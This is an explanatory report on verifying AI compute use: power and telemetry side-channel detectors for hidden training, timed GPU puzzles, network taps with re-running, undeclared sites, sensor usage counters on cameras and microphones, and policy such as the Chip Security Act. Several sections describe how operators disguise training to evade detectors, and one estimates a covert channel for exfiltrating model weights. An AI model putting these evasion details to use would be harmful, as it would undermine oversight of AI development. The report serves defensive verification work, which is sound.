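Power draw can also give clues about whether a chip is doing training or inference. Each training step ends with a weight update, which inference doesn't have. Memory speed limits the update, so it draws power differently from the rest of the step.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes an experiment with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Another 680 recordings contained training that the researchers had disguised in four ways. A classifier trained on the other three disguises detected the hardest one 48 to 88 percent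 of the time, and at least 98 percent with an extra rule for detecting the weight update. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached similar accuracy without a probe. They used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in all.

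Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 percent on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases, where the evader had studied the previous classifier's internals. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging because laws and treaties are concerned with training runs that use thousands of GPUs.

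How much an auditor can rely on these results depends on who might be cheating. If the suspect is a customer renting GPUs, the cloud company collects the readings and the customer can't alter them. If the suspect owns the chips, they can alter the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method then needs the same protected and signed readings as a secure meter. In that case, the classifier would add information about the type of work but would not independently check the counter.

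The classifier also mislabeled other work as training about 3 percent of the time. If 10,000 chips were all running only inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any given moment, so an auditor would need to look for patterns across many chips or over longer periods.

### One meter for the whole site

A probe on every GPU would be expensive to install and guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what can be learned from a single meter on a data centre's supply. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all calculate at the same time and then all exchange results, roughly once a second. The whole site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. The cycle's frequency changes over time, so the method tracks it instead of looking for a fixed one.

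In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needed only two power readings a second. Runs using the most effective disguise escaped detection in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of them over a whole day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. A secure operation counter would record that extra computing, so an operator trying to hide from the power meter would have a larger operation count to explain.

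Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-GPU site, so these figures depend on how realistic their simulated power use is. Other machines with a similar cycle can also set off the detector.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

The detectors described so far look for signs of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. The auditor doesn't have to predict how an operator might disguise training, because the disguised work must closely resemble the declared work to avoid being flagged.

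Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU with a clamp-on probe. In the threat model, the operator controls the software but can't touch the probe. Kimpson trained a detector on recordings of an idle GPU and of a language model processing prompts and generating answers. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

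It also worked as a continuous monitor, raising an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. On the test day, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too little data to establish a rate, but even rare errors matter when there are many chips. At one alarm per 8.8 hours per chip, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. The rate on busy chips is especially uncertain because the GPU ran inference for less than half an hour of the declared work and was idle for the rest.

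The method's main weakness is its reference, the recordings of declared work. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. In one loud failure, the reference left out all idle time, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the GPU was idle. An auditor would notice that immediately and could make new recordings.

The detector fails silently if the operator trains a model while the auditor is recording the reference, because it then treats training as normal. In one test, training made up only about 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm level, but detection of one hidden run fell to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so there was no sign that it had stopped working.

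An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to fit the detector but kept it in those used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. The auditor could discover this fault by running some training openly, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of it and a working one flagged all of it. But this check would not have exposed the corrupted reference, because the monitor using that reference still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training. The auditor therefore needs to supervise the recording and test the monitor with work that closely resembles the declared work.

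Recordings from a single day are also not enough. A reference made from one short session flagged 29 percent of honest inference on other days. Kimpson's main reference was made from several sessions and had almost no such errors.

An alarm means only that the work differed from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. The alarms still help an auditor with an unexplained count, because they show when to look for missing log entries. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. The experiment also left out the type of disguise that had reduced detection most in the two earlier studies.

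### Timing set tasks

An auditor can also test a chip by giving it work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers the case in which the auditor trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. The auditor sends a puzzle based on a fresh random number, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A GPU that is busy with something else should answer more slowly.

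Monfared and colleagues tried puzzles that use different parts of the chip. One requires a huge number of guesses, which a GPU can make in parallel. Another is a chain of calculations that each need the previous result, and a third consists of matrix multiplications that only tensor cores can do quickly. On an Nvidia T4, they timed 300 guessing puzzles with no other work running, 300 alongside a small language model using 2 GB of memory, and 300 alongside a larger one using 9 GB. The puzzles took longer with the small model and longer still with the large one. Luck affects how long guessing takes, so this puzzle needs many repetitions. The chain puzzles gave much steadier times.

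Solving puzzles continuously uses power and computing time that the operator wants for other work. A lighter test checks the GPU's memory. The auditor fills part of it with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that jumps around in that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to free up space, the answer takes longer. At the speeds Petrie and Aarne give for an H100, reading 10 GB takes about 3 milliseconds from the GPU's own memory and about 80 milliseconds over PCIe.

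Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. A late answer suggests that a chip was busy at that moment, but it doesn't show how many operations the chip performed that month. Their method can identify the model of GPU that answered but not the individual chip, so an auditor would have to combine it with device keys or chip fingerprints. It seems most useful for chips the operator has declared idle. Filling their memory with the auditor's data would leave little room for a large model, and the tests would not interrupt legitimate work.

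### Network taps and re-running

None of these measurements shows which job a chip was running. Cankaya expects that verifying only totals, such as the number of training operations or the split between training and inference, will not be enough to stop secret AI development. An auditor would need evidence about individual jobs if, for example, an agreement allowed only approved models or forbade certain uses of them.

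A network tap is a device on a cable that copies or inspects the data passing through. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Combined with Cankaya's plan for checking the records, the system would work like this:

1. The tap computes hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The operator keeps the traffic itself, such as customers' prompts and the model's answers.
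2. A glass splitter on the auditor's cable gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes.
3. Later, the auditor selects some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data that match them.
4. Isolated computers in the operator's building run the same model on the same prompts and compare the answers with the records.
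5. The operator and the auditor each use their own computers for this. If the results agree, the auditor receives the verdict but not the data.

As with hashes sent to an outside notary, the operator can't rewrite its records later. If the data are missing or don't match, the operator has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault, so the difference needs to be investigated.

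Checking by re-running is difficult because tiny rounding differences can change a language model's answer. Several systems can now reproduce answers exactly if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests are the same. Without exact reproduction, an auditor has to tolerate some variation, which an operator could use to send hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the worst case at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could send 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

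The taps are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building unnoticed, but they would not prevent the work itself. Guards and inspectors must also make sure the results have no other way out. No one has built the device, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration version in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Existing network equipment has done similar filtering at that speed.

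### How a count makes re-running easier

A secure meter and re-running complement each other. In the 90-day example, an operator that trained a model above the EU threshold must have falsely declared at least 12.5 percent of the inference.

If 12.5 percent of the declared operations belong to false jobs, and the auditor selects jobs at random with probability proportional to their size, the chance that *n* selections all miss the false jobs is 0.875<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false job with 23 selections, and a 99.9 percent chance with 52. This assumes that re-running a job always exposes a false record and confirms how many operations the job needed.

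Without the count, the auditor would not know how much work the declared jobs should add up to. Even if every selected job were genuine, the chips might have done as much work again with no record of it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Cankaya regards as a possible replacement for re-running once they are practical, would also need the count. They let an operator show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, but they cover only the calculations the operator chooses to prove.

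The methods differ in what they add to a count and in how far anyone has tested them.

| Method | What it adds to a count | What it depends on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on a chip | A rough limit on missed operations | Knowing the energy per operation | Measurements on A100s, using the chips' own sensors |
| Current probe | Signs of training or undeclared work, within seconds | Examples of training, or a sound reference | Measurements on an H200 |
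| Power meter for a site | Signs of a large training run | The regular cycle of training | Simulation |
| The chip's own telemetry | The kind of work | Readings the operator can't alter | Nine GPU models |
| Timed tasks | Whether a chip was busy at a given moment | Known answer times for that model of chip | Two generations of Nvidia GPU |
| Taps and re-running | Which model ran and what it produced | A tap on every cable and reproducible answers | Design and software simulation |

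For a national regulator, current probes on a random sample of chips look like the most practical addition to a counter, because they could be fitted to existing hardware and would not expose the operator's data. Rival states would probably also want taps and re-running, since only these can show what the declared inference was.

### Chips that nobody declared

All of these methods require the auditor to know where the chips are, so an operator with a secret site could still pass every test at its declared sites.

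Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which they intend to be largely independent so that one can still work if another fails. The first is security features built into the chips, which would include a secure meter. Two more use separate devices: network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

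Meters, taps and probes can't provide readings from a building the auditor doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that rely on people to help with every part of verification, including the search for hidden sites. These layers are also the closest to being ready, because they need no new technology, but how well they would work is uncertain. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

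Electricity use is much less helpful in this search than it is at a known site. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that a utility company can see a 10-megawatt load, but the load looks like that of many other industrial customers. The utility also has to cooperate. Monitoring internet traffic has a similar problem, because the heavy communication between GPUs during training stays inside the building. Power records are more useful in combination with satellite images, because together they can reveal an ordinary-looking building that uses far too much electricity for its apparent purpose.

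At 40 percent utilisation, a hidden site of this size, with 10,000 of the accelerators in the 90-day example, could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days. Intelligence or a whistleblower might supply an address before then, but inspectors would still have to enter the building to find out what was inside, and the operator might refuse to let them in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do.

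If inspectors did find undeclared chips, secure meters would become useful again. Each chip's non-resettable lifetime total would show how many operations it had performed before inspectors found it, even if the operator had erased every other record.

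## Counting camera and microphone use

The clinic's camera counter rose by one each time the camera came on. An engineer building such a counter would have to decide which electrical signal means "on", and whether to count activations, seconds of use or pictures. The events are slow enough to count easily. Each second, a microphone for speech commonly takes 16,000 samples (measurements of the sound) and a video camera delivers about 30 frames, while an accelerator performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

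### Where to put the counter

A digital camera or microphone needs power and usually a clock signal, a steady series of pulses that times its measurements. It sends its data to the processor over a link, and driver software on the processor turns it on and off. A counter could monitor the power, the clock signal, the link or the driver.

| Position | What raises the count | What can mislead an auditor |
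|---|---|---|
| Power line | The sensor receives power | A sensor in standby looks the same as one that is recording |
| Clock | The sensor's clock signal starts or keeps running | Some sensors generate their own clock signal |
| Data link | Frames or samples reach the processor | Data may stay inside the sensor's own module |
| Driver software | A program asks for the sensor | Whoever controls the operating system can bypass or alter the driver |

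A power-line counter is hard to evade because a sensor can't record without power, but it can overstate use because some devices keep a sensor in standby so that it starts quickly. The sensor's clock signal is a better guide to whether it is measuring. An analogue microphone has no clock, so its counter would have to monitor the converter that turns the signal into numbers.

Only a data-link counter can measure how much data the sensor delivered, and it misses anything that never crosses the link. *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) proposes sensors that deliberately keep their raw data inside. Its person detector would contain a camera and a small processor but have only three external pins, two for power and one that carries a signal while someone is present. A counter on the signal pin would record people coming and going, but not the pictures the camera took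 all day to detect them.

A counter in the driver could also record which app asked for the sensor, but it would be the easiest to falsify. *Ditio* (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) records sensor use just below the operating system, where the record is harder to falsify. Software controls a sensor by writing to its registers, small storage locations in the hardware, and Ditio records those writes before they take effect. On a Nexus 5 phone, one register that controls the camera's clock was enough to tell whether the camera was on.

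An operator who can open the device might run a wire around the counter, so the counter and sensor should share one sealed package. Even then, the operator could add a second microphone. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues do not claim to protect against such physical attacks, and note that stopping someone from bringing a hidden microphone into a meeting might take a body search. They also cite research that used a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, to recognise speech with limited accuracy, which a microphone counter would not detect.

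### Activations, seconds and frames

*Privacy Guidelines for Internet of Things* (Perera, 2017) lists the duration of data collection, its frequency and the amount of data as separate things to minimise. A sensor counter needs similar distinctions. The table shows how three kinds of count would record four uses of a camera that normally delivers 30 frames a second.

| Use | Activations | Seconds powered | Frames delivered |
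|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-minute consultation | 1 | 1,200 | 36,000 |
| Video for eight hours | 1 | 28,800 | 864,000 |
| One frame a minute for eight hours, with the camera on throughout | 1 | 28,800 | 480 |
| One frame a minute for eight hours, with the camera on for a second each time | 480 | 480 | 480 |

An activation count can't distinguish the first three cases. A count of seconds is the same for eight hours of video and eight hours of occasional stills. A count of frames is much lower for the stills, even though they could show everyone who spent more than a minute in the room. Frames also vary in size. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues tested the Nexus 5 camera at resolutions from 176 × 144 to 1920 × 1080, and a frame at the highest resolution has about 82 times as many pixels as one at the lowest. A byte count would reflect that difference, but it would also depend on compression.

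The number of seconds a sensor was on can help explain its activation count. The clinic's camera had three unexplained activations in March. The clinic's log lists 38 consultations of 20 minutes each and two one-minute tests, a total of 762 minutes. If the camera was on for 762 minutes and 12 seconds, the three activations lasted 12 seconds in total, and someone probably pressed the wrong button each time. If it was on for 792 minutes, they lasted ten minutes each on average, and the auditor should ask what the camera was recording.

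This comparison needs accurate times. If staff round the start and end of each consultation to the nearest minute, each recorded length can be wrong by up to a minute, which adds up to as much as 38 minutes over the month. Honest rounding errors mostly cancel out, so the error in the monthly total has a standard deviation of only about 2.5 minutes. An extra 30 minutes would stand out against honest rounding, but a clinic that rounded every time in its own favour could hide it. The activation count would still show the three extra recordings.

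The activation count, in turn, does not show how long the camera stays on. If a patient withdraws consent halfway through a consultation and the camera runs for another ten minutes, the number of activations is still correct. A device that counts both activations and seconds would reveal both kinds of misuse, and the additional counter needs very little hardware.

Storing the totals is also easy. A 32-bit counter lasts 136 years if it counts seconds and about four and a half years if it counts frames at 30 a second. It would last only three days counting audio samples, so a sample counter should have 64 bits. To count activations, the device can save the new count before the sensor starts. One type of protected flash takes 20 milliseconds to write, so the delay would be shorter than the interval between two video frames. To count seconds, the device could save the total once a minute and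 round up after a power cut, which would add at most a minute each time.

### A microphone that never stops

A voice assistant has to keep its microphone on to hear the wake word, such as "Alexa", that comes before a command. If the owner plugs the assistant in on the last day of March and leaves it alone, a counter of microphone activations will not rise in April, or will rise by one if the power fails once. Someone who saw that reading without knowing how the device worked might conclude that the microphone had hardly been used.

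By contrast, if the microphone stayed on for 30 days, a counter of seconds would rise by 2,592,000, and a counter of samples would rise by about 41 billion at 16,000 samples a second. If the owner gave only 20 five-second commands a day, the commands would total 3,000 seconds, and the microphone would have been on for 864 times as long.

Duration is most useful when the owner expects the microphone to be off for part of the day. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues point out that assistants have a button that turns the microphone off, but a compromised device can ignore the button and still change the colour of its light. If the owner presses the button for eight hours every night, the count for 30 days should be 1,728,000 seconds. A reading of 2,592,000 would mean the microphone had power through every night. The software may have been discarding the sound, but the owner would know the button didn't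 cut the power.

When the microphone is supposed to be on all the time, the owner expects a full count of seconds, so it is more useful to measure how much sound gets past the wake-word detector. If the detector is on a separate chip that passes on raw sound only after it hears the wake word, a second counter at its output could measure this. The 600 commands in the example would add 48 million samples to that counter. A rise of 480 million would mean that the detector had passed on ten times as much sound as the commands account for, either through false triggers or for a more serious reason.

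The second counter has to count raw samples, because data volume can be misleading once software has processed the sound. At two bytes per sample, the owner's commands take up 96 MB as sound. Speech at 150 words a minute takes only about 15 bytes a second as plain text, so a transcript of 30 days of nonstop talking would be about 39 MB. An assistant that converted speech to text before sending it could therefore report everything said in a room and still send less data than the sound of the owner's commands.

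Warden and colleagues would avoid this problem by limiting what the microphone module can send. Their voice-command sensor would contain the microphone and the recognition model, and would output only which of a few words it had recognised. A sensor that recognises only "on" and "off" needs a single signal pin. The module would have no network connection, and nobody could update its software after installation, so turning it into a recorder would require new hardware. However, each product would need an extra processor and, at least at first, would use more power. A model that made mistakes would also be hard to correct.

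### What researchers have built

*Machine Learning Sensors* is a proposal without a usage counter. Three working systems come closer to auditing sensor use. Only Ditio's design uses a hardware counter, and it does so to number log files.

Ditio works in four steps:

1. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, blocks direct access to the sensor's registers. Every attempt to use them then has to go through the hypervisor.
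2. The hypervisor records which register the operating system wanted to use and the value involved, and then carries out the request.
3. When a block of records is full, a trusted execution environment encrypts it, numbers it and adds an authentication code.
4. The operating system stores the sealed block, which it can delete but can't read or alter undetected.

An auditor can then ask whether the sensor was in a particular state between two times. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues wrote a tool that translates this question into a check of the log, with a mathematical proof that the translation is correct. To test the system, they used the Nexus 5's camera during a confidential meeting where video recording was prohibited, and the tool detected it.

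Recording the register accesses had no noticeable effect on the camera's frame rate, but it increased the phone's power use by up to 17 percent while the camera was running. The log grew by 16 kilobytes a minute for the camera and 8 for the microphone. Choosing the right register kept the log small. When the researchers logged every register on the same page of memory, the camera's log grew by 84 megabytes a minute.

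The Nexus 5 version of Ditio ran inside the operating system and relied on it being secure, because the phone's maker didn't let outsiders program the hypervisor or trusted environment. The complete design ran on a development board. The specification for the board's trusted environment includes a 32-bit non-volatile counter, but the board's counter was fixed at 31, so the researchers had to simulate a working one. The counter is designed to start at one for each logging session and reset to zero when the session ends. A gap in the numbers therefore reveals a missing log file, but the counter does not keep a total of camera use.

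An auditor could calculate the number of activations and the seconds of use from a Ditio log, because its records are timestamped. The number of register writes would be a poor substitute, because an audio recording takes only a handful of writes however long it lasts. For the same reason, Mirzamohammadi and colleagues put the system under more strain by recording 60 one-second clips instead of a single one-minute clip.

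A lifetime counter would cover two gaps in Ditio. Ditio logs use only when users turn logging on, and an operator can delete the logs or refuse to hand them over. At the confidential meeting, the host could read each phone's activation and seconds counters at the door and again when the guests leave. Declared use during the meeting is zero, so any rise would be unexplained, even if a guest had erased every log. The host would still need the log to find out when the recording took place.

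*Viola* (Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani, 2016) describes a system designed to warn people while a sensor is on. The system linked the microphone to a blinking light on one phone and the camera to the vibrator on another. It checks each relevant register write before allowing it. If software tries to start the microphone while the light is off, or to turn off the light while the microphone is recording, Viola blocks the attempt and restarts the phone. Users can't see the light when the phone is in a pocket, and Viola doesn't identify the app responsible. It also keeps no usage count, so it gives auditors little evidence of past use. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues suggest using the two systems together, with Viola giving immediate warnings and Ditio recording usage.

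The third system checks what an organisation does with sensor data after collecting it. *IoT Notary* (Panwar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes its use at the University of California, Irvine, where a service tracks how busy buildings are by recording which Wi-Fi access points people's devices connect to. The service has published rules, such as not keeping data about a particular device in a particular building. An Intel SGX enclave checks the records, discards any the rules forbid and adds the rest to a hash-chained log. Users can later check whether the service stored their data.

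Panwar and colleagues tested the system on 110 million connection records from 490 access points over 180 days. The protected logs added 21 percent to the storage needed. They report that a user with a weak computer could check a day's data in less than two seconds. When the records were sorted by access point or by user, the check took 0.71 to 0.89 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for unsorted records in blocks of the same size.

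The tests of IoT Notary included no cameras or microphones, and the system has no hardware usage counter. It also relies on the sensors being trustworthy and impossible to impersonate. A camera that recorded secretly and saved the video elsewhere would leave nothing in the log. A counter in the camera could reveal that recording, and IoT Notary could show whether the declared recordings followed the rules.

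### Lights and access lists on current products

Phones, laptops and AI glasses already have indicators for some sensor use. iPhones and Android phones show a coloured dot on the screen while an app is using the camera or microphone. Most laptops have a light beside the webcam, and Meta's camera glasses have one on the front that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or records video. People have bypassed some of these indicators.

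An indicator light is evidence only to someone watching it at the time. It may also have a narrower meaning than people expect. A recording light can stay off while a microphone listens for its wake word, because the maker doesn't regard listening as recording.

Phones also list which apps used the camera or microphone and when. These lists help an owner who suspects an app, but they usually go back only a day or a week, and the operating system writes them. If the owner is the one being audited, the list is another record under their control. No major maker appears to offer a lifetime count of activations or seconds of use that the owner can't reset.

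Adding a usage counter might not require much new circuitry. If a webcam's light is wired to the camera's power line, the light already receives the signal that the counter needs. The counter would also need protected memory and a key to sign its readings. Many phones and laptops already have both for other purposes.

### The log that EU law will require

For one use of cameras, the EU's AI Act sets out what a log must contain. A remote biometric identification system identifies people at a distance, without their active participation, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must at least be able to record:

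- the date and time at which each use starts and ends
- the database against which the system checked its input
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The last item refers to a separate rule requiring at least two qualified people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

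These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for biometric systems as 2 December 2027.

Article 12 requires start and end times, which an activation count wouldn't provide. But it doesn't require a hardware counter, and the operator may control the log. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, recommends in a non-binding guide that records be complete and protected against unauthorised changes. In its example of face recognition for work attendance, the log also identifies the camera and the place. An auditor could use a hardware count to test whether such a log is complete.

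For example, a railway station might use a camera only for face recognition. The station's log for one month lists 12 uses totaling 30 hours, or 108,000 seconds. If the camera's counter rose by 122,400 seconds that month, four hours are missing from the log. If the counter also shows 13 activations instead of 12, the station may have left out one long session.

The same counter would be useless on an ordinary security camera that records day and night. It would rise by 720 hours in a 30-day month whether the station had run face recognition for 30 hours or 300. The law applies to use of the AI system, so the counter has to be where the recognition happens. If a separate machine does the recognition, a data-link counter at its input could count the frames it receives. But if the recognition is one of many programs on a shared server, no sensor counter can separate it from the other work.

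A count of searches would also cover activity that the required log can omit. Article 12 requires the system to record the input only when a search produces a match. If the station compared 500,000 faces with its database and found 40 matches, the log might contain just 40 faces, while the count would include all 500,000 searches. However, ordinary software would have to increment the count and could skip some searches, as with the TPM counters described earlier. The count would be more reliable if the chip that compared the faces also incremented it.

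AESIA notes that companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. An auditor who reads the counter once a year might therefore find that the operator has lawfully deleted the first half of the log. If use was steady, about half of the year's count would then be unexplained. The auditor can avoid this by reading the counter at least every six months and checking the log each time before the operator deletes it.

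### The picture, its recipients and its later use

At 30 frames per second, a camera's counter rises by 36,000 frames in 20 minutes, whether the lens faces a patient, a wall or a closed cover. The counts of seconds and frames limit how much the camera could have recorded, but an auditor would need the video or a witness to learn what it showed. Asking for the video may also harm the patient's privacy more than the original recording did.

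The count also can't show who received a recording. Each frame crosses the data link once, and software can then copy the file any number of times without using the camera again. Network records can provide some evidence of who received it. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues describe TLS-RaR, a system that stores a device's encrypted internet traffic and later obtains the keys from the device, so that an auditor can read what it sent. But if the device stores a recording without sending it, only the sensor count would show that the camera had been on.

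The camera's count also does not show whether an AI model processed the pictures. Even if an operation counter on a nearby accelerator rose at the same time, the accelerator could have been doing unrelated work. The analysis may also happen much later. A clinic that keeps its March videos could run face recognition on them in June, and the camera's counter would not rise.

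## Who would require, read and pay for the counters

No published law or contract appears to require a non-resettable usage counter on an AI chip. To require one, the parties would first have to agree on who installs the counter, who reads it, and what happens if the operator can't explain part of the count.

Ansari compares 20 hardware mechanisms in four settings: self-regulation by companies, regulation within one country, agreements between two states, and a treaty with its own inspectors. The table covers usage counters in similar settings, but it combines the two kinds of international agreement and adds cloud contracts, because a chipmaker already imposes some monitoring through them.

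| Setting | Who installs the counter | Who reads it | What an unexplained count leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-check | The company, using counters its chips already have | Its own staff | An internal inquiry |
| Cloud contract | The chipmaker or the cloud company | The same company | Questions, then a suspended account or lost supplies |
| National regulation | The chipmaker, because a law requires it | A regulator or independent auditor | A demand for records, an inspection, perhaps a fine |
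| Agreement between states | Chipmakers, using a design that both states have examined | A joint inspection body | A visit, on terms agreed beforehand |

In Ansari's mapping, on-chip metering is a core part of a treaty. Regulation within one country can start with records that cloud companies already keep. Self-regulation effectively rules out anything that requires new hardware or cooperation between competitors. Counters are therefore most useful when the operator may be a state, but they are also hardest to protect in that case.

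### Self-checks and cloud contracts

A company that audits itself mainly wants to catch an employee or intruder who uses its chips without permission. Ordinary performance counters may be good enough for this, as long as the culprit isn't an administrator who can reset them. Outsiders would have less reason than the company to believe the audit's result.

Cloud companies already record their customers' chip-hours for billing, and they can suspend accounts. Ansari describes a proposal for them to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. However, a customer can divide the work among several companies. Ansari cites a RAND example in which a developer could have hidden the 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations that trained the language model BLOOM by splitting them into 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> each.

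Nvidia monitors some of its customers with software called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program that collects readings such as utilisation, power use and location, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The software can't disable a GPU, and it was optional at first (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). Nvidia now requires it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

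On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use the software to show US export inspectors which chips they have and where. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs but that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says Nvidia has not given a start date.

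Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing in use to a contractual usage reading, but it isn't a usage counter. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, it relies partly on DCGM, the monitoring tool described earlier. It therefore misses any work done while the customer has the program switched off. The software can check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but this doesn't prove that the utilisation record is complete.

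### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip verification is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed that defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

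The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Acceptable mechanisms would include inspections, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place. The purpose is to detect chips diverted to countries such as China, so a chip used for forbidden work would still pass if it were where it was supposed to be.

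A usage counter could not be part of the first requirements, because those must use techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. It might be required later, because Commerce must assess possible improvements within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and then has up to two more years to require them. If the bill becomes law this month, the first assessment could lead to a requirement as late as December 2030. The requirement would not cover chips in the United States, where an auditor would need other legal authority.

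The June text also includes reporting provisions that a regulator might adapt for unexplained counts. Commerce may require companies to report evidence of tampering, and to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. Commerce may also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, which an auditor of usage counters would need.

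Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so an operator could prepare for each visit. Counters would help inspectors detect one such preparation, returning chips to storage after using them elsewhere, because the chips' totals would have risen.

### From location to use

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country without importing any. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November therefore requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that serve countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing the use of computing over time.

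Such rules make a usage count more relevant. eTeknix also reports that Nvidia has limited the share of chips that cloud companies may rent out for Chinese AI development. Suppose the limit were 10 percent of a company's operations. If rental records assigned 9 percent to Chinese customers but left another 5 percent unexplained, the true share could be as high as 14 percent. The counter would reveal the gap, but the auditor would still need customer records to find out who was responsible for it.

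Once chips have counters, a government could also require their use through individual export licences. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

### Proposals for agreements between rivals

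*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out a programme from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. One of its seven areas is faster development of verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. The recommendations are meant to cost little even if the feared risks never appear, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A research programme on counters would fit these criteria more easily than an immediate mandate.

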